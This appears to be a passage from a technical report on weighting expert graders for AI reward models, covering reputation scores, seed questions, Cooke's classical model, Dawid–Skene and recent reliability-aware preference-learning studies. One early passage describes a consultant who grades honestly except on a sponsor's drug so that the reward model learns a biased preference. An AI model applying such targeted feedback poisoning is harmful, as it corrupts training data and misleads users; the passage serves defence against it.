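Reputation thresholds keep out newcomers as well as cheats. Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) reports that Reddit is reducing its reliance on *karma*, its reputation score, because karma rules had blocked many genuine new users. Reddit plans to depend more on automated systems that detect abuse. Stack Overflow (2025) likewise introduced "free votes" for users who have too few points to vote normally. An AI developer who sets a reputation threshold might exclude a young researcher who knows a new method better than anyone with a long record.

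### A score worth more than a badge

A score that determines what work an expert gets and how much influence they have is more valuable to game than any of these. Ten hours a week at the advertised $400 an hour comes to $200,000 over 50 weeks. Few graders earn that much, but someone who expected to could justify spending months building a reputation, or buying an account from someone who had already built one.

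Outsiders may want influence over the model more than they want the pay. Suppose a consultant to a drug company grades 1,000 medical answers, 20 of which concern the company's drug. The consultant grades the other 980 honestly and is right on 90% of them, but always gives the wrong grade on the 20. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88.2%, so the consultant keeps a high weight. If few other experts grade answers about that drug, the reward model will learn the consultant's preference and apply it to every new answer on the subject.

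Separate scores for each topic would expose the consultant only if the developer knew the right answers about the drug. Each score would also be noisier because it would rest on fewer grades. Capping weights is a cruder protection. If one checker has a weight of 10 and nine others have a weight of 1, the first checker decides every vote. With a cap of 3, that checker needs at least four others to agree to win a vote. The cap also limits an honest expert who is right when the other nine are wrong.

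## Weighting experts by their answers to questions with known answers

A developer can test experts with seed questions, which have known answers, and weight each expert by the results instead of by votes. Experts are paid for the time they spend on these questions, so testing is worthwhile only if an expert's standing is a poor guide to their accuracy.

### Status and accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) compared participants' status with how well they answered factual questions at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, and ranged from novices to people with decades of experience. They rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected each person in the room to do on the questions. They then answered five to ten questions privately, saw one another's answers, usually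 discussed them, and answered again.

Participants mostly agreed about who the experts were. The ratings people received from others correlated with their self-ratings (0.68 to 0.94) and their years of experience (0.49 to 0.84). The correlations with accuracy were much weaker. In the first round they ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, where a positive value means that higher-rated people were more accurate. None of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant in either round.

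These results do not rule out a modest link between status and accuracy. With 20 people, a correlation has to exceed 0.44 to be statistically significant, and five to ten questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly. Higher-rated people did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, and the average correlation was 0.17 in the first round and 0.21 in the second. But even a correlation of 0.21 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy, so a developer who set weights by status would mostly be adding noise.

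In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock describe Tetlock's study of political forecasting, in which some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many sources and admitted doubt did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. Gardner and Tetlock thought that the predictive value a doctorate or professorship added to the knowledge of an attentive newspaper reader was "disconcertingly close to zero".

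Popular accounts often exaggerate this result. Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. In 2022 and 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Forecasting also differs from checking, because a political event can depend on an accident that nobody could foresee, while a cardiologist checking a diagnosis usually has the relevant evidence.

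Credentials can be useful when they closely match the task. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people with a formal qualification in wound care made the right diagnosis 85% of the time, compared with 73.1% for people with little work experience. The qualification had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but years of experience did not. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear differences by title, employer or age among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, though those who had published were better calibrated.

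Weights based on citations did worse than weights based on seed questions in a study cited by Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. Citation-based weights also tend to leave out people who work in industry and rarely publish, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*.

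### The best weights for yes-or-no judgements

Suppose several checkers judge whether a step in a proof is valid. Before anyone votes, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and checker i is right with probability pᵢ in either case. A "yes" vote from this checker is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if the step is valid as it would be if the step were invalid. If the checkers make their errors independently, the developer can multiply these ratios together to get the odds that the step is valid. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

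ln(odds of yes) = total weight of the yes votes − total weight of the no votes

where the weight of checker i is

wᵢ = ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

The answer with the greater total weight is more probable, so no other way of counting the same votes can be right more often. A checker who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

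A checker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and one who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. If three 65% checkers say "yes" and the 90% checker says "no", the weights total 1.86 for "yes" and 2.20 for "no". The verdict is therefore "no", which has a 58% chance of being right. A fourth 65% checker voting "yes" would raise that side to 2.48 and reverse the verdict. If weights were proportional to accuracy, the three checkers would outweigh the one by 1.95 to 0.9, and the verdict would be the less likely answer.

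If these four people had equal votes and settled ties with a coin flip, they would be right about 80% of the time. Log-odds weights would raise that to 90%, but only because the best checker would then decide every case. The other three would affect only how confident the developer should be in the answer.

In practice, the developer has to estimate each checker's accuracy from their answers to the seed questions. Someone who is right 65% of the time has an 8.6% chance of getting at least nine out of ten seed questions right. Among ten such people, there is a 59% chance that at least one will do so and receive a weight of 2.20 or more, instead of the 0.62 that matches their true accuracy. A perfect score would produce an infinite weight. One remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record, which reduces the weight for nine out of ten to 1.61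 and the weight for ten out of ten to 2.40.

The formula also assumes that checkers make errors independently. Eight checkers who are each right 65% of the time have a combined weight of 4.95, enough to outvote two who are each right 90% of the time and have a combined weight of 4.39. But if the eight copied their answers from the same chatbot, their combined weight should be only 0.62. A developer cannot detect this from individual seed scores, but could look for checkers who get the same seeds wrong.

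### Cooke's classical model

Counting right answers ignores how sure the expert was. Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, scores experts on questions with known answers, called seed questions. It measures both calibration, which is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches how often they are right, and how much their answers narrow down the possibilities. Analysts have applied it to risks such as volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease, where the answer is a quantity that nobody can yet measure.

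The analyst first collects seed questions from the experts' field. For a study of the American steel industry, Dong and colleagues suggest asking what share of the country's pig iron Indiana consumed in a given period. For each question, the expert gives three numbers. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values over many questions.

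The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit this pattern. In the notation of Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, N is the number of seeds, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval k and pₖ is the share that should have fallen there. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose two experts answer ten seeds:

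| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest interval | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Cautious expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For the cautious expert, the sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89, which corresponds to a score of 0.83. That is the highest score possible with ten seeds, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall in each outer interval. The overconfident expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for only four of the ten seeds, and a well-calibrated person would do that badly about once in 500 tests.

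Calibration alone would reward an expert who knew very little but gave suitably wide ranges. The information score corrects for this. The analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If interval k covers a share rₖ of that range, the information score for the question is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Suppose a seed question asks what percentage of patients with certain symptoms turned out to have a clot in the lung, and the full range is 0 to 100. The cautious expert answers 20, 50 and 80, which gives an information score of 0.23. The overconfident expert answers 40, 50 and 60, which gives a score of 1.15. If they get the same scores on the other seed questions, their averages are also 0.23 and 1.15.

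An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Here the products are 0.19 and 0.002, so the cautious expert gets 99% of the weight despite being much less precise. The analyst can set a cutoff and give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below it. The usual "optimised" version tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined answer the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. The final answer to each real question is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

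Calibration usually dominates the weights because it varies much more than information. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst's. Many experts do badly. When Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 studies, 75% were below 0.05.

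A developer could use the classical model for judgements about quantities, such as a patient's chance of recovery under the treatment an AI model recommends. The classical model does not directly fit preference comparisons or yes-or-no verdicts, because these have no 5% and 95% points.

### Performance weights against equal weights

The 33 studies had panels of 4 to 21 experts, who each answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Colson and Cooke scored the combined answers by the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights on this score in 32 studies. But the test greatly favoured performance weights, because the same seed questions determined both the weights and the score, and the cutoff was chosen to maximise that score.

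For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seeds and tested the combined answers on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split, so a study with ten seeds had 45 pairs of test questions. Performance weights now beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur 0.1% of the time. But the typical score for performance weights fell from 3.36 times the equal-weight score to 1.44 times.

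The advantage of performance weights over equal weights came entirely from narrower distributions. On the test questions, their answers were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the developer will use the answers, and a developer who mainly fears confident mistakes could reasonably choose equal weights.

The results also varied. The performance-weighted score was 7.5 times the equal-weight score in one study and less than half of it in another. The method did best when at least one expert was well calibrated, which makes sense because it is mainly meant to identify such experts.

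Critics have reached less favourable conclusions. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and tested the result on the missing one. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one seed biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the missing tail. Leaving out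 a head lowers the forecast for heads to 32% in the same way.

This bias also affects tests that leave out 20% of the seeds, so it may have made Colson and Cooke's result less favourable than it should have been. But Calleo identifies a bias in the other direction. If the answers to the seeds share a cause, such as an unexpected recession, an expert who happened to be right about it will do well on both the training and the test questions. Cooke's example also shows that a single question can move the weights a lot, which is itself a weakness.

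Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Clemen proposed checking whether the middle of the combined distribution was close to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which performance weights came closer by that measure in 74% of 75 million test predictions. The number of predictions makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all come from different splits of the same 62 studies.

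*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) also examined single best estimates, using 530 experts and 580 seeds. The baseline was an equally weighted average of the experts' middle estimates. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved on this by 46%, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. A developer who asks only for a best guess therefore loses information that no weighting can recover. Wild guesses can also distort the baseline. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' errors can be so extreme that averaging more of them may not bring the result closer to a stable value. Grades out of ten avoid this problem because they have a fixed maximum.

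Weights can help only if experts differ in skill. An earlier version of the 2020 paper, by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), tested whether the differences between experts in 49 studies could be due to chance. The results suggest that in about ten of those studies, the experts did not differ in skill. This supports testing experts in general, but a developer cannot assume that every panel contains experts who deserve more weight.

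Telling experts apart can also take many more seed questions than most studies use. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The classical model needs fewer if one expert is far worse than the other, as in the worked example, but ten seeds will not reliably separate two good experts.

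Discussion may work better than either kind of weighting. Williams and colleagues compared the methods during preparations for a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. Both equal weights and the classical model did better than individual experts, but the best results came from a structured meeting in which the experts agreed on one distribution. But the result comes from a single group, and the meeting gave the experts a second attempt at seed questions they had already answered on their own.

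### When optimising the weights backfires

Calleo also tested the classical model on simulated experts, which can answer as many new questions as needed. Each panel had eight experts, who answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. Half the experts were biased or overconfident in one type of panel, while the other type had six well-calibrated experts and two with mild faults. Calleo compared plain performance weights, which have no cutoff, with the usual optimised ones.

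The table shows the error on new questions divided by the error with equal weights, so values below 1 are better. It also shows the effective number of experts, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights and equals 8 when eight experts have equal weights.

| Panel | Seeds | Error, plain weights | Effective experts, plain | Error, optimised weights | Effective experts, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
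| Half with faults | Independent | 0.83 | 3.1 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Half with faults | Strongly related | 0.83 | 2.8 | 0.96 | 1.3 |
| Mostly well calibrated | Independent | 0.84 | 4.4 | 1.01 | 1.3 |
| Mostly well calibrated | Strongly related | 0.81 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

Plain weights reduced the error by 16–19%. Optimisation gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and gained little or nothing. It selects whoever did best on 20 particular seed questions and discards others whose knowledge would have helped with new questions. A developer who uses performance weights should therefore probably keep several experts in the panel, even if one scores best on the seed questions.

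Perfectly calibrated experts can also score badly when seeds share a cause. Suppose a developer takes 30 seeds from one hospital's records in one winter. If a bad flu season pushed many of the true values above what anyone expected, a perfectly calibrated doctor would appear to have made many separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations with 30 moderately related seeds, 26% of perfectly calibrated experts got a calibration score below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Adding seeds made this worse, and up to 68% scored below 0.05 with 100 strongly related seeds.

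In three real studies of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Correcting for this makes the scores fairer but did not improve the simulated forecasts. With strongly related seeds and half the experts at fault, the error under plain weights rose slightly, from 0.83 to 0.86. The uncorrected score penalised all the experts too heavily, but it still penalised the worst ones most. The correction matters more if the developer uses a fixed pass mark to decide whom to dismiss.

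### Weighting a panel of language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, apply what they call "Cooke-style" weights to panels of language models. They keep Cooke's seeds but replace the product of calibration and information with a simpler score. Each model states a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. Its weight is proportional to

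exp(average of ln(probability it gave to the correct answer))

A model's weight, before scaling, is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers on the seed questions, whose answers are already known. The weight falls sharply if the model is confident and wrong. If two models each get nine out of ten seed questions right, counting right answers would weight them equally. But if one gives the correct answer 80% on those nine and 20% on the question it misses, its weight is 0.70. If the other gives 99% on the nine and 0.1% on its miss, its weight is 0.50.

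Zheng and Zhang used questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. They used a random fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. They then compared giving each model a separate weight for each subject with giving it a single overall weight. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the remaining questions.

| Panel and test | Equal weights | One overall weight | Weights by subject | Best single model |
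|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 86.0 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.1 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.5 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

Weighting helped most when the models differed in quality. Even then, most of the benefit came from undoing the damage that the weaker models caused under equal weights. On the harder test, the developer would have done just as well using only the best model.

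The advantage over equal weights was much greater when some panel members were unreliable. The researchers added five artificial experts to three real models. The artificial experts were generally accurate but confidently wrong about economics, like the consultant who grades honestly except on the employer's drug. On economics questions, accuracy was 67% with equal weights, 85% with overall weights and 89% with weights by subject. The method detected the bad experts because the seed questions included economics.

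Separate weights for each subject require more seeds than overall weights. In the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, they did worse than overall weights with five seeds per subject (85.9% against 86.5%) but better with 50 (87.4% against 86.8%). Models can answer thousands of seeds cheaply, but a human expert who took six minutes per question would need 50 hours to answer 50 seeds in each of ten subjects, which would cost $20,000 at $400 an hour.

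### From answerable questions to harder ones

In all these tests of the weights, the seeds and the test questions came from the same pool or followed the same simulated pattern. The tests show that performance on some questions predicts performance on similar ones, but not whether it predicts performance on the harder, unsettled questions where a developer needs help. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers rarely learn the true values of the quantities a study was set up to estimate.

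The weights can do harm when the seed questions are easier than the questions the experts are needed for. Suppose a generalist gets 95% of the seed questions right and a specialist gets 90%. Their log-odds weights are 2.94 and 2.20, so the generalist's answer is chosen whenever they disagree. But on hard questions, the generalist is right only 55% of the time and the specialist 80%, so the correct weights would be 0.20 and 1.39. If their errors are independent, the generalist is right in only 23% of their disagreements about hard questions.

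The weighting error can be even worse if a hard question misleads most experts. Someone who answers 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly would earn a weight of 1.39 from easy seed questions, although their correct weight on hard questions is −0.41. More easy seed questions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong weight.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy on one set of questions carries over to others. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and on questions outside their own field. In forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues later scored, accuracy also fell more slowly over time on subjects where specialists had an advantage in short-term forecasts. They warn that their samples were small and that forecasters had little time to think.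 Long-term forecasts are also harder mainly because more can happen in the meantime, whereas proofs are harder to check because they take more knowledge or a longer chain of reasoning.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants took a quiz and then estimated whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Their overall quiz scores did not convincingly predict their accuracy, and neither did their education, publications or experience. In an exploratory analysis, the part of the quiz about statistical concepts seemed more useful than the part about research on replication. If this holds more generally, a seed question should require the same skill as the real task. For example, a question about a famous theorem would be a poor test of whether someone can find a gap in an unfamiliar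 proof.

Seed questions can be hard for the people who answer them. Burgman and colleagues took some of theirs from unpublished experimental results. A developer could do the same with unpublished proofs, or have several specialists spend weeks on a model's answer and then see which checkers reach the same verdict in an afternoon. These questions would be much closer to the real work, but each would be expensive and usable only until its answer became known.

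As models improve, easy seed questions also become less useful for finding checkers who can work without a model. A chatbot can answer most questions from the settled part of a field, so a checker who secretly relies on one may score higher than a specialist who does not. The developer would then give the most weight to someone who passes on a model's judgement. Harder seed questions would expose this checker only if the chatbot cannot answer them correctly and someone else has already established the right answer.

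## Estimating reliability from agreement alone

Without seed questions, a developer can judge the checkers only by the answers each of them gave. Those answers can be enough to estimate each checker's accuracy, if the checkers make their errors independently.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose three mathematicians judge whether each of a thousand proofs is valid. The first and second agree on 74% of the proofs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Two people agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If checker i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is correct, then

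agreement between i and j = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

Let eᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula then simplifies to

2 × agreement − 1 = eᵢeⱼ

The three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and the first mathematician is right 90% of the time. The same steps, which don't require an answer key, show that the second is right 80% of the time and the third 70%.

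With only two checkers there would be one equation and two unknowns. Even with three, e₁ could be −0.8 instead of 0.8, because both have the same square. Mathematicians who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as mathematicians who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore requires the analyst to settle the sign in advance, for example by naming one annotator known to be informative. Many methods instead assume that most people are right more often than wrong.

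### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) is the source of the standard method for larger groups. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, where many entries contain errors and the true response is often unavailable. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each possible true answer.

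The table matters when a checker makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose a lenient checker passes 95% of valid proofs and 40% of invalid ones. A "valid" verdict from this checker is weak evidence, because it is only 2.4 times as likely for a valid proof as for an invalid one. An "invalid" verdict is 12 times as likely for an invalid proof as for a valid one. Now suppose valid and invalid proofs are equally common, and the lenient checker rejects a proof that two others, each right 75% of the time, accept. The odds that the proof is valid are 3 × 3 / 12, or 0.75 to 1, so it is probably invalid even though two of the three checkers accepted it.

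Since the developer knows neither the answers nor the error rates, the method estimates each from the other:

1. Guess the answers from the votes. If two of three checkers call a proof valid, treat it as valid with a probability of 67%.
2. Estimate each checker's error rates as if these guesses were the truth, counting that proof as two-thirds of a valid one and one-third of an invalid one. Estimate how common valid proofs are in the same way.
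3. Recalculate the probability of each answer. For "valid", multiply the share of proofs that are valid by the chance that each checker would vote as they did on a valid proof. Do the same for "invalid", and scale the two results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an example of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Each round leaves the recorded votes at least as probable under the model as before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is not the best overall. Statisticians have since applied the model to other experts. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, for example, uses it to combine anaesthetists' ratings of patients and dentists' assessments of teeth.

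*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares the Dawid–Skene model with simpler rules, using simulated annotators. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators and three labels per item, majority voting and a single reliability weight per annotator each recovered 85.4% of the true labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7%. If weights are proportional to accuracy, one person can never outvote two others who are each right more than half the time, so such weights change nothing in a panel of three. When annotators' errors depended on the true answer, the two simpler rules recovered 79.4% and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%.

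### Reliability inside preference comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and the same idea fits inside the Bradley–Terry formula. As Liu and colleagues explain, several researchers add a reliability parameter β for each annotator:

P(checker j prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−βⱼ(r(A) − r(B)))]

If answer A's reward is 2 higher than answer B's, a checker with a β of 1 prefers A 88% of the time, one with a β of 0.5 prefers it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0 chooses at random. A checker with a β of −1 prefers A only 12% of the time, perhaps because they misread which end of the scale was good. The developer can still learn from this checker's judgements by reversing them. During training, β also scales each comparison's effect on the reward, so judgements from a checker whose β is near zero change it very little.

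An older approach, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a fixed probability of reporting the preference that the formula predicts. This describes carelessness, whereas β describes difficulty in telling similar answers apart. If the gap in rewards grows from 2 to 6, the checker with a β of 0.5 prefers the better answer 95% of the time. A careless checker who clicks the wrong button on one comparison in five will get no more than 80% right, however large the gap. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) continues this line of work by estimating workers' competence and the rewards together.

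Estimating the rewards and the β values together does not determine either uniquely. Doubling every reward and halving every β gives the same predictions, which does little harm. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β also gives the same predictions, but a model trained on the reversed rewards will learn to write the worst answers.

A single β for each person also assumes that the person is equally reliable on everything. Liu and colleagues describe newer models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, an earlier workshop paper, adjusts the formula to account for how well an annotator is likely to judge the output. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

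### Tests with simulated annotators

*Trustworthy Active Learning through Reputation and Weighted Voting Mechanisms* (2025) comes closest to a literal reputation system. An image classifier repeatedly selects the images for which its predictions are least certain, and a panel of 5, 15 or 30 simulated annotators votes on the labels. Each annotator has a separate reputation for each image class, based on agreement with the rest of the panel, known accuracy or both. The study used four standard image datasets.

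On handwritten digits, with 30 highly expert annotators and reputations based only on agreement, the classifier reached 98% accuracy, compared with 57% for a baseline. But the study does not define the baseline, and its accuracy is the same for every panel size, so it does not appear to be an unweighted vote by the same panel. Much of the gain may come from having more voters, so the study gives little evidence that the weights helped. The discussion also contradicts some results. It describes reputations based only on agreement as worse, but with 15 highly expert annotators they produced 93% accuracy on digits, compared with 83% for reputations based only on known accuracy.

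Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) tested reversed judgements more carefully in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Their method learns a β for each expert and a shared reward, and it works even if no two experts judge the same pair. All their experts were simulated. They ran the method 200 times on each of three panels with known preferences, and the table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

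| Panel | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

If the reward starts at zero, the first training step weights all experts equally, so the larger group sets the reward's direction. Later steps increase trust in experts who agree with that direction and invert the feedback of those who disagree. If the reward starts at large random values, it already has a direction before any feedback is used, and training may increase trust in whichever experts happen to agree with it. With ten experts and a zero start, the direction was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the groups were equal in size.

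Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with the learned rewards. With three reliable experts and one reversed one, a robot that had to sweep an object into a hole succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as with the best competing method. Reversed judgements help only if each can be traced to the expert who made it, but a reversed expert was often more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable, two random and one reversed expert produced an average score of 533, compared with 263 when a third random expert replaced the reversed one.

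### Tests with real annotators

The strongest evidence from real people concerns crowd workers. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model on individual labels and estimate each annotator's expertise at the same time. If a question has K possible answers, they assume that

P(annotator i gives answer y) = βᵢ × (model's probability for y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

β runs from 0, for an annotator who guesses, to 1, for one who answers as the model predicts. Because the method compares each annotator with the model's predictions, it works even when every item has only one label. Dawid–Skene has no agreement to measure in that case.

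Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with real labels. On comments that might contain personal attacks, with one label each, the model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary training. With all the labels for each comment, the same model reached 93.5% with REALM, 91.6% with Dawid–Skene and 84.9% with majority voting. Across the three datasets whose workers varied widely in quality, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points.

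These gains are probably larger than a developer would see with professionals, because the researchers deliberately kept only the best and worst workers, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 for the personal attacks. On the fourth dataset, where trained raters of similar quality labelled emotions, REALM's lead ranged from −0.2 to 0.4 points. Experts who have passed the same examinations may resemble these raters more than they resemble a mix of careful and careless workers.

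With simulated annotators, REALM also beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons. In one difficult case, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. On a science test with four possible answers, a model trained on all their labels got 56.6% right with REALM, 44.9% with ordinary training and 19.4% with Dawid–Skene, which is worse than guessing. The unreliable majority pulled Dawid–Skene's estimates toward the wrong consensus. REALM probably did better partly because the language model already had some knowledge of the subject. A developer cannot rely on that knowledge when the labels are meant to check answers the model may have got wrong.

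Only the fourth method, RGPO (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*), had data from real domain experts. It runs Dawid–Skene on preference comparisons in which the answer can be A, B or a tie. It then drops the pairs it classes as ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, some of them domain experts. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but no annotator identities, so the researchers used each judgement's position in the list as a substitute for identity. Gains on HelpSteer2 are therefore weaker evidence about weighting annotators by reliability.

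Adding RGPO to direct preference optimisation on MultiPref raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered the other model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gain on MultiPref came with another training method, SimPO, which with RGPO raised the second model's win rate on a conversation benchmark from 69.1% to 85.4%. Adjusted for answer length, the rise was smaller, from 73.1% to 80.1%. These benchmarks use automated judges, so the results do not show that experts would prefer the new answers.

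Some of the improvement may come from discarding doubtful pairs. The share of MultiPref comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% with equal votes to 29% with RGPO, leaving 19% fewer pairs for training. To test this, Huang and colleagues removed the pairs annotators had felt least confident about. That raised the first model's Arena-Hard result to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's. The reliability estimates do seem to have helped, because the result fell to 42.5%, below ordinary training, when they were removed and the weighting by agreement was kept.

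Two features of the scores could still disadvantage specialists. Most annotators with very low reliability scores had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate, and scarce specialists might also judge too few. RGPO also averages accuracy over the three possible verdicts (first response better, second response better, or tie). An expert who always recognises the better response but never reports a tie would score 100%, 100% and 0%, which averages to 67%, close to the MultiPref annotators' average of 65%.

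### Why two answers make reliability hard to estimate

REALM ranked the simulated annotators correctly in every panel of three, and mostly correctly in panels of five and ten, but its estimates were sometimes far from the correct values. The table shows its estimates for an annotator who was right 90% of the time, in a panel with two others who were right 10% of the time. The third column gives the β that would match 90% accuracy. With two possible answers, for example, β is 0.80, because 0.80 + 0.20/2 = 0.90.

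| Test | Possible answers | β matching 90% accuracy | REALM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the estimate of 0.28 implies that the reliable annotator was right only 64% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the model's predictions and random guesses are hardest to tell apart when there are only two answers. In that case the formula becomes

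P(annotator i gives answer y) = 1/2 + βᵢ × (model's probability for y − 1/2)

so the labels reveal only the product of the annotator's reliability and the model's confidence. If an annotator gives an answer 64% of the time, β could be 0.28 with a model that is certain of that answer, or 0.80 with a model that gives it a probability of 67.5%.

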